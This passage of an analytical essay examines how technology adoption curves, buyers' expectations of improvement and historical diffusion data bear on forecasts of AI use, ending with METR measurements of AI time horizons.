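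Mobile phones also show how much a ceiling depends on what the forecaster counts. Peres and colleagues note that penetration had passed 100% in several developed countries, because people had more than one handset or number. A model that set the ceiling at one phone per person would have failed there, although the share of people with a phone could still have followed an S-curve.

If new generations keep raising the ceiling, total use need not follow an S-curve. Suppose a new version comes out every year, spreads with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and opens up as much new use as the one before. After a slow start, total use rises in a straight line for as long as new versions keep coming. If each version instead opens up twice as much new use as the last, total use eventually doubles every year, even though the use of each version follows an ordinary S-curve. Total use then stays at about 5% of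 the ceiling, because most of the ceiling comes from versions that have barely begun to spread. The number of users could not keep doubling for long, but the amount of work people do with AI might.

### Three stacked curves for AI

Dean Barr's *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* applies this idea to firms. Barr argues that a single logistic curve sets AI's ceiling too low, and that electricity and computing both spread in waves, each starting before the previous one had finished.

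Barr's replacement has three logistic curves, which add up to a firm's score out of 10:

| Wave | Ceiling | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Older machine learning and routine automation | 4.0 | 18 months |
| Generative AI and AI agents | 3.5 | 36 months |
| Autonomous AI systems | 2.5 | 60 months |

These ceilings still add up to the single curve's 10. What moves the total is a separate multiplier,

1 + θ(C − 1),

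where C is an index of AI benchmark scores and θ measures how much an industry benefits when AI improves. Barr sets θ at 0.31 for healthcare and 0.09 for construction, where better models have so far made little difference to physical work on site.

This is a sensible way to connect a ceiling to capability, but Barr caps the multiplier at 1.35 to avoid extrapolating beyond the evidence. Barr projects that C will rise from about 1.9 in early 2026 to about 2.49 in 2027. The formula would then give healthcare a multiplier of 1.46, which is above the cap, so healthcare's ceiling would already have stopped rising. Barr considers using a curve with gradually diminishing returns instead of the cap, but says that the combined data on benchmarks and adoption, which start in early 2024, cover too short a period to calibrate one.

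The three curves predict specific times at which a firm's progress should slow, because each is steep enough to be nearly complete before the next gets going. With Barr's base values, progress slows to about a fifth of its peak rate after 27 months, at a score near 4, and almost stops after four years, at a score near 7.5. If firms' progress slowed and sped up again on that schedule, it would be good evidence for separate waves.

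Barr does not test whether adoption comes in three waves. The framework uses a firm's current score to assign it a month on the curve. Any score between 0 and 10 corresponds to some month, so no single score can contradict the curve. Barr also compares the 2021 scores of ten companies with the later growth of their profit margins, and the two rankings agree fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.82. That supports the scoring system, on a very small sample, but is not evidence about the three waves.

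### Why early data cannot settle the ceiling

Adding curves makes a good fit easier to get and less informative. Each logistic curve has its own ceiling, slope and midpoint, so a model with three curves has nine adjustable numbers. With enough steep curves, one for each rise in the data, a modeller can reproduce any series that never falls. A modeller who adds another curve whenever adoption passes the forecast can therefore always fit the past data.

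Even a single ceiling is hard to estimate early, and the Bass equation shows why. If S is the number of people who have adopted so far and m is the ceiling, new adoption in the next period is

pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S².

Langrené and colleagues list this among the standard ways to estimate the model. The last term eventually makes the curve bend. When 2% of the market has adopted, that term offsets only about 2% of the growth from imitation, so errors of a few per cent in the sales figures are enough to hide it. The first term also contains m, but a large market with a low p fits the data as well as a small market with a high p.

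Real sales figures are often worse than that. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online textbook chapter, points out that they usually mix first purchases with repeat purchases and begin only once a product is selling well. Lilien and colleagues add that a firm has already made its main investment decisions by the time there are enough observations for good estimates.

Better estimation methods help a little. Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison in which a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters its best guesses, gave unbiased estimates from data that ended before the sales peak. But by the time sales are close to their peak, more than 40% of the market may already have adopted the product.

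The difficulty is greater with stacked curves, because a wave that has not started has almost no effect on the data. After 27 months, Barr's third wave contributes less than 0.0001 to a firm's score. If its ceiling were 25 instead of 2.5, the score would still change by less than 0.001.

### What would make such a model testable

A modeller can give up some of this freedom, for example by starting a new curve only when a system is released that passes a performance level chosen beforehand. If the modeller instead adds a wave after seeing a bend in the adoption data, the wave's fit to that bend does not test the model.

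Requiring the generations to share parameters also helps. Norton and Bass used the same p and q for every generation, so the first generation's curve constrained the second's. Islam and Meade could reject that assumption because it was so restrictive. If every wave has its own slope, as in Barr's model, the early waves are little help in predicting the later ones.

The best protection is to measure improvement separately. *A Population-Growth Model for Multiple Generations of Technology Products* does this for Intel's high-end desktop processors, using each chip's measured performance as its competitive strength. The model was better suited than the Bass and Norton–Bass models to forecasting many months or years ahead. Performance alone also worked better than performance per dollar, probably because buyers of the most expensive processors cared little about price. Modellers have to choose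 between these measures before seeing the sales, because choosing afterwards would make it much easier to fit the data.

Barr's values for θ could support a test of this kind. A forecaster would fit S-curves with fixed ceilings to early AI use in several industries, then wait for AI to improve. If improvement raises the ceiling, use should exceed the forecast by more in healthcare than in construction, and by more after a large rise in capability than after a small one. If the forecasts miss by similar proportions in every industry, regardless of θ, the errors more likely come from the usual difficulty of estimating a ceiling from early data.

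## When faster improvement makes buyers wait

In most of the models so far, improvement attracts buyers. It can also delay them, because someone who expects a much better or cheaper version next year has a reason not to buy this year's. Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in 1976, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He argued that a firm may turn down a profitable machine because it expects the machine to improve, a choice that looks irrational to an observer who assumes the machine will stay as it is.

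In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David concludes that if a government policy speeds up innovation among machine makers, their customers may put off buying because they will expect anything they buy now to lose its value sooner. This seems to contradict the weak form of the claim, that faster improvement means faster adoption.

### When to buy a machine that keeps getting cheaper

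David and Olsen worked out how long a firm should wait. Suppose a machine costs k and would earn its owner an extra B a year. (In the reaper model k measured how alike the farms were, but here it is a price.) By waiting a year, the firm gives up B. In return it saves a year's interest on the money, rk, and then pays a lower price. The rule, as David sets it out, is to buy when the loss from waiting equals the gain:

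B = rk + the price fall expected over the year.

If the price falls at a steady rate m, the expected fall is mk, and the firm should buy when

k = B/(r + m).

A firm that ignored future price falls would buy as soon as the price was down to B/r. The firm that looks ahead holds out for less. If the price starts at k₀, the best delay is

T = ln[(r + m)k₀/B]/m,

or zero if that comes out negative.

The table gives results for two firms when interest is 5% and the machine costs 100 at launch. One firm would gain 10 a year from the machine and the other 2. The rates are continuous, so 20% means the price drops by about 18% over a year, and 100% means it halves about every eight months.

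| Rate of price fall | Price at which the firm gaining 10 buys | Its delay in years | Delay of the firm gaining 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 67 | 4.1 | 20.1 |
| 20% | 40 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 18 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 9.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

For the firm gaining 10, faster improvement first lengthens the delay and then shortens it. The delay is longest, at a little over 4.6 years, when the price falls by about 16% or 17% a year. Faster improvement makes the firm hold out for a lower price, but it also brings any given price sooner, and at faster rates the second effect is stronger.

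The firm does better by waiting. A permanent gain of 10 a year is worth 200 at 5% interest, so buying at launch for 100 would leave the firm 100 better off. Waiting 4.6 years and paying 40 would leave it 127 better off in today's money.

For the firm gaining 2, faster improvement shortens the delay at every rate. Its gain is worth only 40, so it would not have bought at launch. Faster improvement also brings the product sooner to any other buyer for whom it is unprofitable at launch, so Rosenberg's effect can postpone purchases only by customers who could have used the first version profitably. The two firms in the table end up buying 1.6 years apart instead of 32.

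If firms' gains follow a log-logistic distribution, as the farm sizes did, adoption is still logistic and its slope is still proportional to m. Compared with firms that ignore future price falls, firms that look ahead adopt about eight years later when the price falls at 20% a year, and three years later when it falls at 100%. This delay shifts the whole curve to the right without flattening it, so the weak form of the claim still holds when improvement is steady.

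### When expectations change

Adoption is harder to describe with an S-curve when the rate of improvement changes. Suppose a machine's price has been falling at 5% a year and buyers expected that to continue, so every firm whose yearly gain from the machine is at least 10% of its price has already bought one. Then they learn that the price will fall at 20% a year from now on. Buying now makes sense only for firms whose yearly gain is at least 25% of the price, and those firms already have the machine, so nobody buys for 4.6 years. After that, adoption resumes with a slope four times as steep as before.

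A forecaster would probably mistake this pause for the ceiling, as with the plateau in the network model. Here, though, buyers are only delaying their purchases, and the number of eventual users has not changed.

What happens when improvement stops can show whether buyers have been waiting. In the simple threshold model, adoption stops too. If buyers have been waiting for improvements and realise that no more are coming, adoption jumps before it stops. With interest at 5%, the gain that justifies a purchase drops from 25% of the price to 5%, and every firm whose gain falls between those two levels buys at once. Contagion and simple thresholds could not easily explain a rush of purchases after technical progress disappoints.

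### Uncertainty about the next version

Real buyers do not know the future price. Balcer and Lippman allowed for this in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), where a firm expects a series of improvements but does not know when they will come. The firm revises its expectations as the time since the last improvement grows. Its best policy is to buy when the gap between its own technology and the best available exceeds a threshold. If no advance arrives for long enough, the firm may buy the same machine it rejected earlier.

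Balcer and Lippman also thought they had proved that faster technical change always raises the threshold. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in the proof and gave a numerical counterexample. So even the gap that triggers a purchase need not grow with the pace of change. This differs from David and Olsen's rule, in which the delay rises and then falls but the price firms wait for always falls as m rises.

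*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model from *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) in which a firm can pay in each period for information about how large the next improvement will be. The larger the improvement the firm expects, the more inclined it is to put off its decision about the current version.

In *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) modelled improvements whose arrival and size are both uncertain. They found that firms following the best policy adopt more slowly than firms using the usual investment test, which is to buy whenever discounted earnings exceed cost. For example, a tool might cost 100 and be worth 120 to a firm over its life, with an even chance that a version worth 200 will be on sale next year for the same price. Buying now gains the firm 20. Waiting gains it either 100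 or 20 next year, which averages 60, or about 57 in today's money. Waiting is therefore better, even though buying now passes the usual test.

Being able to upgrade later does not remove the problem in this example, because the better version would cost another 100 and add only 80 to the value of a tool the firm already had. Farzin and colleagues concluded that when a firm can switch technologies several times, the usual test gives the right answer for every switch except the last. Hoppe reports that Doraszelski later found otherwise. In his result, firms should hold out for more than the usual test requires even when they can switch repeatedly, as long as the number of switches is limited. For a technology with frequent new versions, Doraszelski's result justifies much more waiting than the earlier one.

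### Evidence that firms wait

Weiss tested the idea on makers of printed circuit boards who were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a way of soldering components directly onto a board's surface. Weiss used a multinomial logit model, which estimates how a firm's circumstances affect the probability of each of several decisions. According to Hoppe, uncertainty about technical progress made firms less likely to adopt the version then on sale. Firms with more of the skill and knowledge needed to search for information were also less likely to adopt early.

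The more surprising finding is that skilled firms did not adopt first, as the best-informed firms should have if ignorance were the main cause of delay. Jensen had predicted in an earlier theoretical paper that such firms would wait longer, because a firm that learns quickly gains more from waiting and can be choosier.

But Weiss measured the effect of uncertainty about progress, not the effect of its speed. Progress can be fast and still predictable, as when a firm is quite sure that prices will halve next year. The test supports Rosenberg's general point that expectations matter, but it doesn't show how much longer firms wait when improvement is faster. Hoppe also describes Karshenas and Stoneman's study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, which included price expectations directly and found that they played a significant part in when firms adopted the tools.

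A long delay in adoption doesn't by itself show that buyers were waiting for a technology to improve. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel, in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of American steel capacity. Doraszelski argues that firms may have been waiting for the furnace to improve. David describes another reason for such delays that doesn't depend on expectations of improvement. A company with an old plant compares the full cost of a new one with only the running costs of the old, so it can make sense to keep an outdated plant going for years.

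Rivals can shorten the wait. If the first firm to adopt takes profits from the others, each firm has a reason to adopt slightly before its rivals, and Hoppe explains how this can make the first adoption happen much earlier. As evidence, Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers in the 1960s. In towns where only one of two newspapers remained, that newspaper was less likely to install offset presses. Rivals can also lengthen the wait, because a firm can let a competitor try the technology first and learn from the result for free.

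### Subscriptions and the cost of reorganising

David and Olsen's rule applies to a purchase the buyer cannot undo. They assume that the machine lasts forever, that nobody will buy it second-hand, that no other major innovation is in sight and that everyone knows how the price will move. David shows that the assumption about other innovations is easy to relax by adding the yearly risk of obsolescence to the interest rate. In the example with prices falling at 20% a year, a 10% yearly risk that something different replaces the machine lengthens the best delay from 4.6 to 6.3 years.

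AI companies mostly sell access by the month or charge by usage. A subscriber usually gets the next version without buying anything new, and can leave if a competitor's is better, so has no reason to wait for a better model before subscribing. A month's use is worth having if it brings in more than that month's fee. A firm that buys its own chips to run AI is much more like a farmer buying a reaper.

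The subscription may be only a small part of the cost, though. Similarly, farmers bought fairly cheap hybrid corn seed each year, but David points out that they might also need fertiliser tanks, more water and new ways of controlling weeds to get the full benefit. They could keep using the tanks and the well if they changed seed supplier.

A firm that retrains its staff and redesigns their work around AI makes the same kind of investment. Whether it has a reason to wait depends on how much of that investment will still be useful with the next version. Suppose the redesign costs 100 and interest is 5%. If the redesign stays useful forever, it is worth doing once AI adds 5 a year after fees. If a new version makes it useless after five years on average, the gain has to be 25 a year, and if that happens after one year on average, 105 a year.

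A shorter generation time can therefore discourage reorganisation even when users can switch to the new model for free. Unlike the delay in buying a machine, the delay in reorganising does not necessarily shrink as improvement gets faster. Machine prices fall more quickly, but retraining people may cost as much as before. The gain from using AI may still grow fast enough to justify the investment. If managers expect next year's AI to do part of the reorganising, like Amodei's model that rewrites old software, they also have Rosenberg's reason to wait.

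How much of the investment carries over will vary. Cleaning up a company's records and deciding who may see them should be useful with any model, but elaborate instructions written to work around one model's mistakes probably won't be. If a lot of the work is specific to one model, the breadth of AI use could grow quickly while its depth lags, because opening an account takes far less money and effort than reorganising around a tool that will soon change.

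### Skills tied to one version

*Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) models an economy in which each technology requires skills that are useful only with that technology. Under fairly general conditions, each technology reaches its peak use some time after it appears, because workers have built up skills in the older ones.

When technical change is faster, however, skilled workers in the model are concentrated in more recent technologies, and diffusion speeds up. This may be because skills in an old technology are worth less when it falls behind sooner, so workers have less reason to stay with it. A firm that can buy only once may gain by waiting for a better version, but workers cannot avoid obsolescence by waiting when their next set of skills will also soon be out of date.

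Chari and Hopenhayn compare economies that have already adjusted to different rates of technological change. Their result counts against the idea that adoption must be permanently slow wherever skills go out of date quickly. It does not rule out a slow and costly period just after the rate rises, which may be closer to the position of firms adopting AI.

### Whether faster innovation slows growth

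*The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026) makes a much broader claim, that "the faster we innovate, the slower we grow". In this *Fortune* commentary, Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, argues that over five decades consumers have taken up digital technology very quickly while productivity growth has declined. Smartphones reached 80% of Americans in seven years, while enterprise resource planning systems, the software companies use to run their finances and operations, took 33 years to reach 57% of American firms.

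Lu thinks the cause was overhead, not the firms waiting for better software. Lu adds up government spending, companies' selling and administrative costs, and the cost of complying with regulations, and finds that the total passed 47% of American GDP around 2000. Growth has not stayed above 2.5% since. In the 1960s, when the total was below 35%, growth was about twice as fast.

These are two opposite trends in one country, and many other things changed over the same period. Also, if overhead slows growth, it would do so whether innovation was fast or slow. Lu's argument might explain why growth has been disappointing despite rapid innovation, which is different from the slogan's claim that the innovation is to blame.

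The contrast between smartphones and company software is more persuasive, and it fits the sunk-cost account at least as well as the overhead account. A person can start using a new phone in an afternoon. A company that installs a planning system has to change the way many of its departments work, and it can't easily change them back. Lu also cites survey evidence that the firms getting the most from AI were three times as likely to have redesigned whole workflows.

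Hornstein and Krusell (1996) present a more careful version of the paradox in *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* They discuss evidence that technical change embodied in new equipment may have sped up around the time productivity growth slowed in the United States and elsewhere. To estimate how much this could have affected measured productivity, they use a model in which machines of different ages work side by side. Their argument concerns what happens when the rate of improvement rises, and it does not imply that rapid improvement permanently holds back growth.

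David and Olsen's rule leads to a similar conclusion. If the price of the machine in the table falls at 20% a year instead of 5%, the firm gaining 10 waits 4.6 years to buy it, and output is lower during that time. But the firm gaining 2 gets its machine almost 20 years sooner.

For the slowdown to last, improvement would have to keep surprising buyers. Suppose they always expect the current rate of improvement to continue, the rate starts at 20% a year, and interest is 5%. To stop any new firm from buying, the rate of improvement would have to rise by 5 percentage points a year at first, and by 105 points a year once it reached 100%. It would have to become infinite within about four and a half years.

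## Data on past technologies

If improvement sets the slope of the adoption curve, technologies that improved faster should also have spread faster. Few researchers have checked this across many products. Woo and Magee (2017) did so in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, for 18 products launched in the United States between 1898 and 1997, including cars, tractors, washing machines, mobile phones and hospital scanners.

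### Faster improvement and faster spread

For each product, Woo and Magee recorded how many percentage points adoption gained per year from launch to 10%, from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50%. This avoids estimating a ceiling on adoption. It also shows how unevenly a product can spread. Videotape recorders took 19 years to reach 10% of American households and only another five to reach 50%.

The measure of improvement was the performance of the main technology inside each product, such as the power per kilogram of the electric motors in washing machines or the amount of data an optical disc holds per unit of volume. Yearly improvement ranged from 2.8% for tractor engines to 47.5% for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

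Products based on faster-improving technologies tended to spread faster. The correlation between the two rates was 0.53 up to 10% adoption, 0.38 from 10% to 30%, and 0.34 from 30% to 50%. Up to 10% adoption, an extra ten percentage points of yearly improvement was associated with about 36% faster spread, or 24% after Woo and Magee controlled for the product's price and whether it was sold to households. From 30% to 50%, the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

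The products fall into two groups by launch date, with none launched between 1936 and 1965. The last three columns give the average gain in adoption, in percentage points a year.

| Launched | Products | Average yearly improvement | Up to 10% | 10% to 30% | 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–1936 | 7 | 3.5% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1965–1997 | 11 | 31.8% | 1.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 |

The later group improved about nine times as fast but spread only two or three times as fast. In the threshold model, it would also have spread about nine times as fast if buyers had varied equally in both groups. One likely reason for the gap is that a component can improve much faster than the product around it. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make a personal computer twice as useful to its owner.

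A bigger problem is that the two groups differ in much more than improvement. By 1965 Americans were richer, nearly all of them had electricity, and companies could advertise on television. Woo and Magee do not control for launch date, which correlates at 0.84 with the improvement rate in their data and predicts early adoption slightly better than improvement does. Adding launch year to their simplest regression cuts the estimated effect of improvement by about three-quarters, leaving it smaller than its standard error. Among the 11 later products, improvement and early adoption speed are nearly uncorrelated, and after 10% adoption the faster improvers spread more slowly, perhaps because several of them were expensive computers and scanners.

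Eighteen products are too few to show that improvement had no effect, especially as they draw on only 11 technologies. But this study supports the weak form of the claim less than the headline correlation suggests, because later products both improved faster and spread faster, and we can't tell from the data how much one had to do with the other.

### Why adoption levels off

Woo and Magee also asked whether technologies stop improving at about the time adoption slows. They compared the improvement rate up to the date a product reached 10% of its market with the rate up to the date it reached 50%. The second rate was lower for ten products and higher for eight, which is about what chance would produce. They conclude that adoption levels off because the market fills up, not because the technology stops getting better.

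If that is right, rapid improvement does not prevent an S-curve from flattening. Woo and Magee point out that much-improved versions of a product keep spreading after the market is full, but statisticians either don't count this as adoption or count it under a new name, as when laptops followed desktop computers.

The test is weaker than it sounds, though, because the longer period contains the shorter one and ends at 50%, before most adoption curves have flattened. The figures for washing machines show how this overlap can hide a slowdown. Electric motors improved by 5.5% a year between 1881 and 1929, but by 3.5% between 1881 and 1966. For the average to fall that far, motors must have improved by only about 1% a year between 1929 and 1966, while washing machines spread from 10% to 50% of households.

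All 18 products also passed 50% adoption. A product that stalled at 20% because engineers could not improve it any further would not be in the sample, so the study doesn't show how often that happens. The conclusion about saturation is safe for products that nearly everyone ended up owning, but less so for those that levelled off halfway.

### Whether adoption has sped up over time

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, studied 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its adoption ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. The estimated speed of adoption therefore doubled in 34 years, an increase of about 2% a year.

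Van den Bulte could explain almost all of the differences in speed without measuring improvement, using growth in purchasing power, fluctuations in unemployment, and changes in the population and in the kinds of product on sale. Once past 5% adoption, products that needed a lot of supporting infrastructure, such as televisions and mobile phones, spread faster than others. So did personal computers and video recorders, which had competing technical standards early on. After accounting for all these factors, Van den Bulte found no remaining trend towards faster adoption.

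Rising incomes fit a threshold model well, because they make a product affordable to more people, just as a falling price does. Improvement could still have played a part, since personal computers and video recorders also improved quickly, and a statistical control for products with competing standards would absorb some of that effect. Van den Bulte's measure also leaves out the period before adoption reaches 5%, and Woo and Magee found their strongest correlation early on.

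*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. (The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45.) The lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

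Comin and Hobijn did not try to explain the trend, and they have no separate measure of how fast each technology improved. The trend was already under way in the age of steamships and telegraphs, so the unusually rapid improvement of digital technology can't have caused it. It also can't stay linear indefinitely, because a lag can't fall below zero.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a more recent study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. It estimates an average lag of 41 years, but the lag varies widely among recent technologies. It was two years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks, 14 for personal computers, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

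Solar cells became far cheaper during those 56 years, so rapid improvement does not guarantee a short lag. The threshold model explains this because when a technology starts to pay depends on how far its price has to fall as well as on how fast it falls. If the price drops at a continuous rate of 20% a year and has to fall to a hundredth of its starting level, the wait is about 23 years. The wait is the same if the price drops at 10% a year and has to fall to a tenth.

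The lags also depend on what researchers count. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973. Their 4G figures count everyone who lives within reach of a network, so a phone company can raise them by extending coverage, even if no residents choose to use it.

### Use that keeps growing

Most of this evidence records only whether a technology was adopted, but Comin and Hobijn's data include depth of use, such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the amount of electricity it produces. Comin and Hobijn say S-curves describe such measures poorly. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, likewise finds that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once depth is included.

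In the form that Fink and colleagues use to introduce the method, the curve is

ln Y = c + gt + β ln(t − T),

where Y is the output produced with the technology, T is the date it arrived in the country, g is a steady growth rate, and c and β are constants. The yearly growth rate of use is then g + β/(t − T). If g is 2% and β is 1, use grows by 12% a year ten years after the technology arrives and by 4% a year after fifty years. Growth keeps slowing towards 2%, but use never reaches a ceiling.

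Comin and Hobijn estimate T, the year a technology arrives in a country, from how sharply that country's curve bends. For merchant steamships, the American curve implies arrival in 1813. Argentina's curve is steeper and implies 1868, and Japan's implies 1901.

These results support only one part of the strong form of the claim, that total use can keep growing long after the number of users has levelled off. A technology that sped up its own adoption should show steady or rising percentage growth, but this equation could not have revealed that pattern, because percentage growth in it falls from the start. Comin and Hobijn also discarded nearly a third of their estimates as implausible because the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before invention. One reason for such estimates was that a country's use had curved upwards instead of flattening. They associate those cases with upheavals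 such as civil war and decolonisation in Africa, which seems reasonable, but discarding them makes the final sample poorly suited to detecting accelerating use.

### Hybrid corn and the problem of causes

Griliches's study of hybrid corn is the classic example of a good fit that does not establish the cause. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Hybrid corn*, his logistic curves explained at least 98% of the variation in the data. Griliches linked steeper slopes to larger profits.

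But farmers may also have copied their neighbours, or waited to see how their neighbours' harvests turned out. And seed companies kept breeding hybrids for new areas, so each year's seed may have suited farmers whom the previous year's seed did not, as in the threshold model of the reaper. A fit of 98% is little evidence for one of these explanations over another.

Young proposed looking at how adoption accelerates instead of at its overall shape. Let p be the share of people who have adopted, and let p′ be the speed at which that share is growing. The test uses the quantity

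H = p′/[p(1 − p)],

which is the rate at which the log of adopters over non-adopters rises. On a logistic curve H is constant. Young proves that if people adopt through contagion, including some influence from outside such as advertising, H has to fall throughout, no matter how much people differ in how easily they catch on. Adoption also can't accelerate after half the population has adopted.

Young compares two curves that look almost identical on a graph. One comes from a Bass model with an imitation rate of 0.75 and an outside influence of 0.0025. The other follows p′ = p^1.2(1 − p), where p is the share who have adopted, starting from 1%. Between 1% and 50% adoption, H, which is p′ divided by p(1 − p), falls from 1.0 to about 0.76 in the Bass model but rises from 0.40 to 0.87 in the other. The rise means that contagion could not have produced the second curve, which few people would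 guess from the graph.

The spread of microwave ovens in American homes departs slightly from the rule for contagion. The log ratio rose by about 0.25 a year between 1980 and 1982 and by 0.37 a year between 1984 and 1987, though survey error may account for some of the difference.

Adoption follows another pattern when people learn from other people's results. In Young's model, each adopter keeps generating evidence, which gradually persuades increasingly sceptical people. Adoption slows at the very beginning because the few initial enthusiasts have soon all adopted but have not yet produced much evidence. It may then grow faster than exponentially as evidence accumulates and each new piece convinces more people than the last.

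Young illustrated the test with data that Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had collected from farmers in two Iowa communities. Adoption accelerated too strongly in the early years to fit a contagion model, and a learning model fit better. Griliches's data also show very strong early acceleration. The learning model predicts an initial slowdown, but Young notes that the slowdown need not appear when evidence arrives in bunches, as it does for farmers, who see the results of a new seed only once a year, at harvest.

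The test is stronger evidence against contagion than for learning. Outside changes such as a falling price can produce almost any rising curve, so better or cheaper seed could also explain the acceleration. To distinguish improvement from learning, a researcher would need separate yearly figures on how much each new hybrid raised yields, or evidence of what individual farmers knew when they switched.

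### The oxygen furnace

Firms can be slow to adopt a technology that is already much better than their own, as they were with the basic oxygen furnace. According to ASM International, it turned iron into steel in 45 minutes, while the open-hearth furnaces that American companies were using took eight hours. Time's *Austria Steel's Magic Wand* reported that it made steel for about $3 a ton less than an efficient open hearth and cost half as much to build.

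The usual claim that major American producers ignored the basic oxygen furnace until 1964 depends on which companies count as major. McLouth Steel, a small Michigan company, installed one in 1954, and Jones & Laughlin followed in 1959. U.S. Steel built its first two in 1963, when 21 were already in operation according to ASM International, and Bethlehem Steel built its first two in 1964.

Bethlehem was building new open-hearth furnaces at its Sparrows Point plant while companies in other countries were installing oxygen furnaces. Sunk costs can explain why a company keeps running an old furnace, but not why it builds another of the same kind. Bethlehem's managers may have doubted that the oxygen process would work on a large scale, since McLouth's first unit held only 35 tons. The process also really only worked next to a blast furnace, according to EBSCO's *Voest Develops the Basic Oxygen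 Process for Steelmaking*. Dofasco, a Canadian company that adopted it in 1954, had recently built a blast furnace but still had to find furnace linings that would last and a way to control the pollution.

The improvement rate can't explain why some companies adopted oxygen steel earlier than others, because they could all choose from the same furnaces at the same time. Fink and colleagues estimate an average adoption lag of 14 years across 35 countries, with a standard deviation of seven years. Comin and Hobijn find that Japan's lag was five years shorter than that of other rich countries. Companies in Europe and Japan were rebuilding plants destroyed in the Second World War, so they needed new furnaces anyway.

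### Beyond the range of past experience

MRI improved fastest in Woo and Magee's sample, at 47.5% a year, which means that its performance doubled about every 18 months. Their results cannot be extended to a technology that improves much faster. If performance doubled every four months, their simplest equation would predict that the product reaches 10% of its market in about two weeks. The equation assumes that each extra percentage point in the annual improvement rate multiplies the speed of adoption by the same factor, which may be a fair approximation within the sample but soon gives absurd results outside it.

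Past technologies also had little part in designing their own successors. Computers come closest to being an exception, because engineers have long used them to design new chips. In the data Woo and Magee use, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 36% a year between 1972 and 2006, and a constant growth rate fits the series very closely. The growth rate therefore did not keep rising, despite decades of this feedback. Using computers may have helped to sustain growth as chips became harder to design, but people still did most of the thinking, and these studies include no technology for which they did not.

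## Measurements of AI use set against the speed of AI progress

AI allows a more direct test of adoption models than most past products, because its rate of improvement seems to have changed while people were adopting it. In the threshold and substitution models, the log of the ratio of users to non-users rises at a speed proportional to the rate of improvement. If AI progress became twice as fast, the log ratio should have started rising about twice as fast too, perhaps after a delay. In a contagion model, it could have kept rising at the same speed.

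### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has AI models try the same tasks. The models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

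METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. At the newer rate, the horizon grows by a factor of ten in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the earlier rate.

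It is less clear when the change began, because a seven-month average over six years could hide an earlier speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a separate estimate for Anthropic's models, but METR considers that estimate quite uncertain.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that matters less here because the prediction depends on their growth rate.

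Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the recent speed-up more impressive, because models had already passed the easier range by March 2025.

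A bigger doubt is whether the speed-up extends beyond software. The research group Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but all three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Someone who uses AI to write letters may have noticed much less improvement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the trend is misleading even for technical work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam compares this with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, which imply a horizon of about 12 minutes, and says that the internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October. The gap between 26.7 hours and 12 minutes may be partly an artefact. If a fifth of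 real requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information, no task is short enough for 80% success. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, although it was measured over only four months. If Naam is right about growth, the weak form of the claim no longer implies much of a speed-up in use.

### Users of ChatGPT and Gemini

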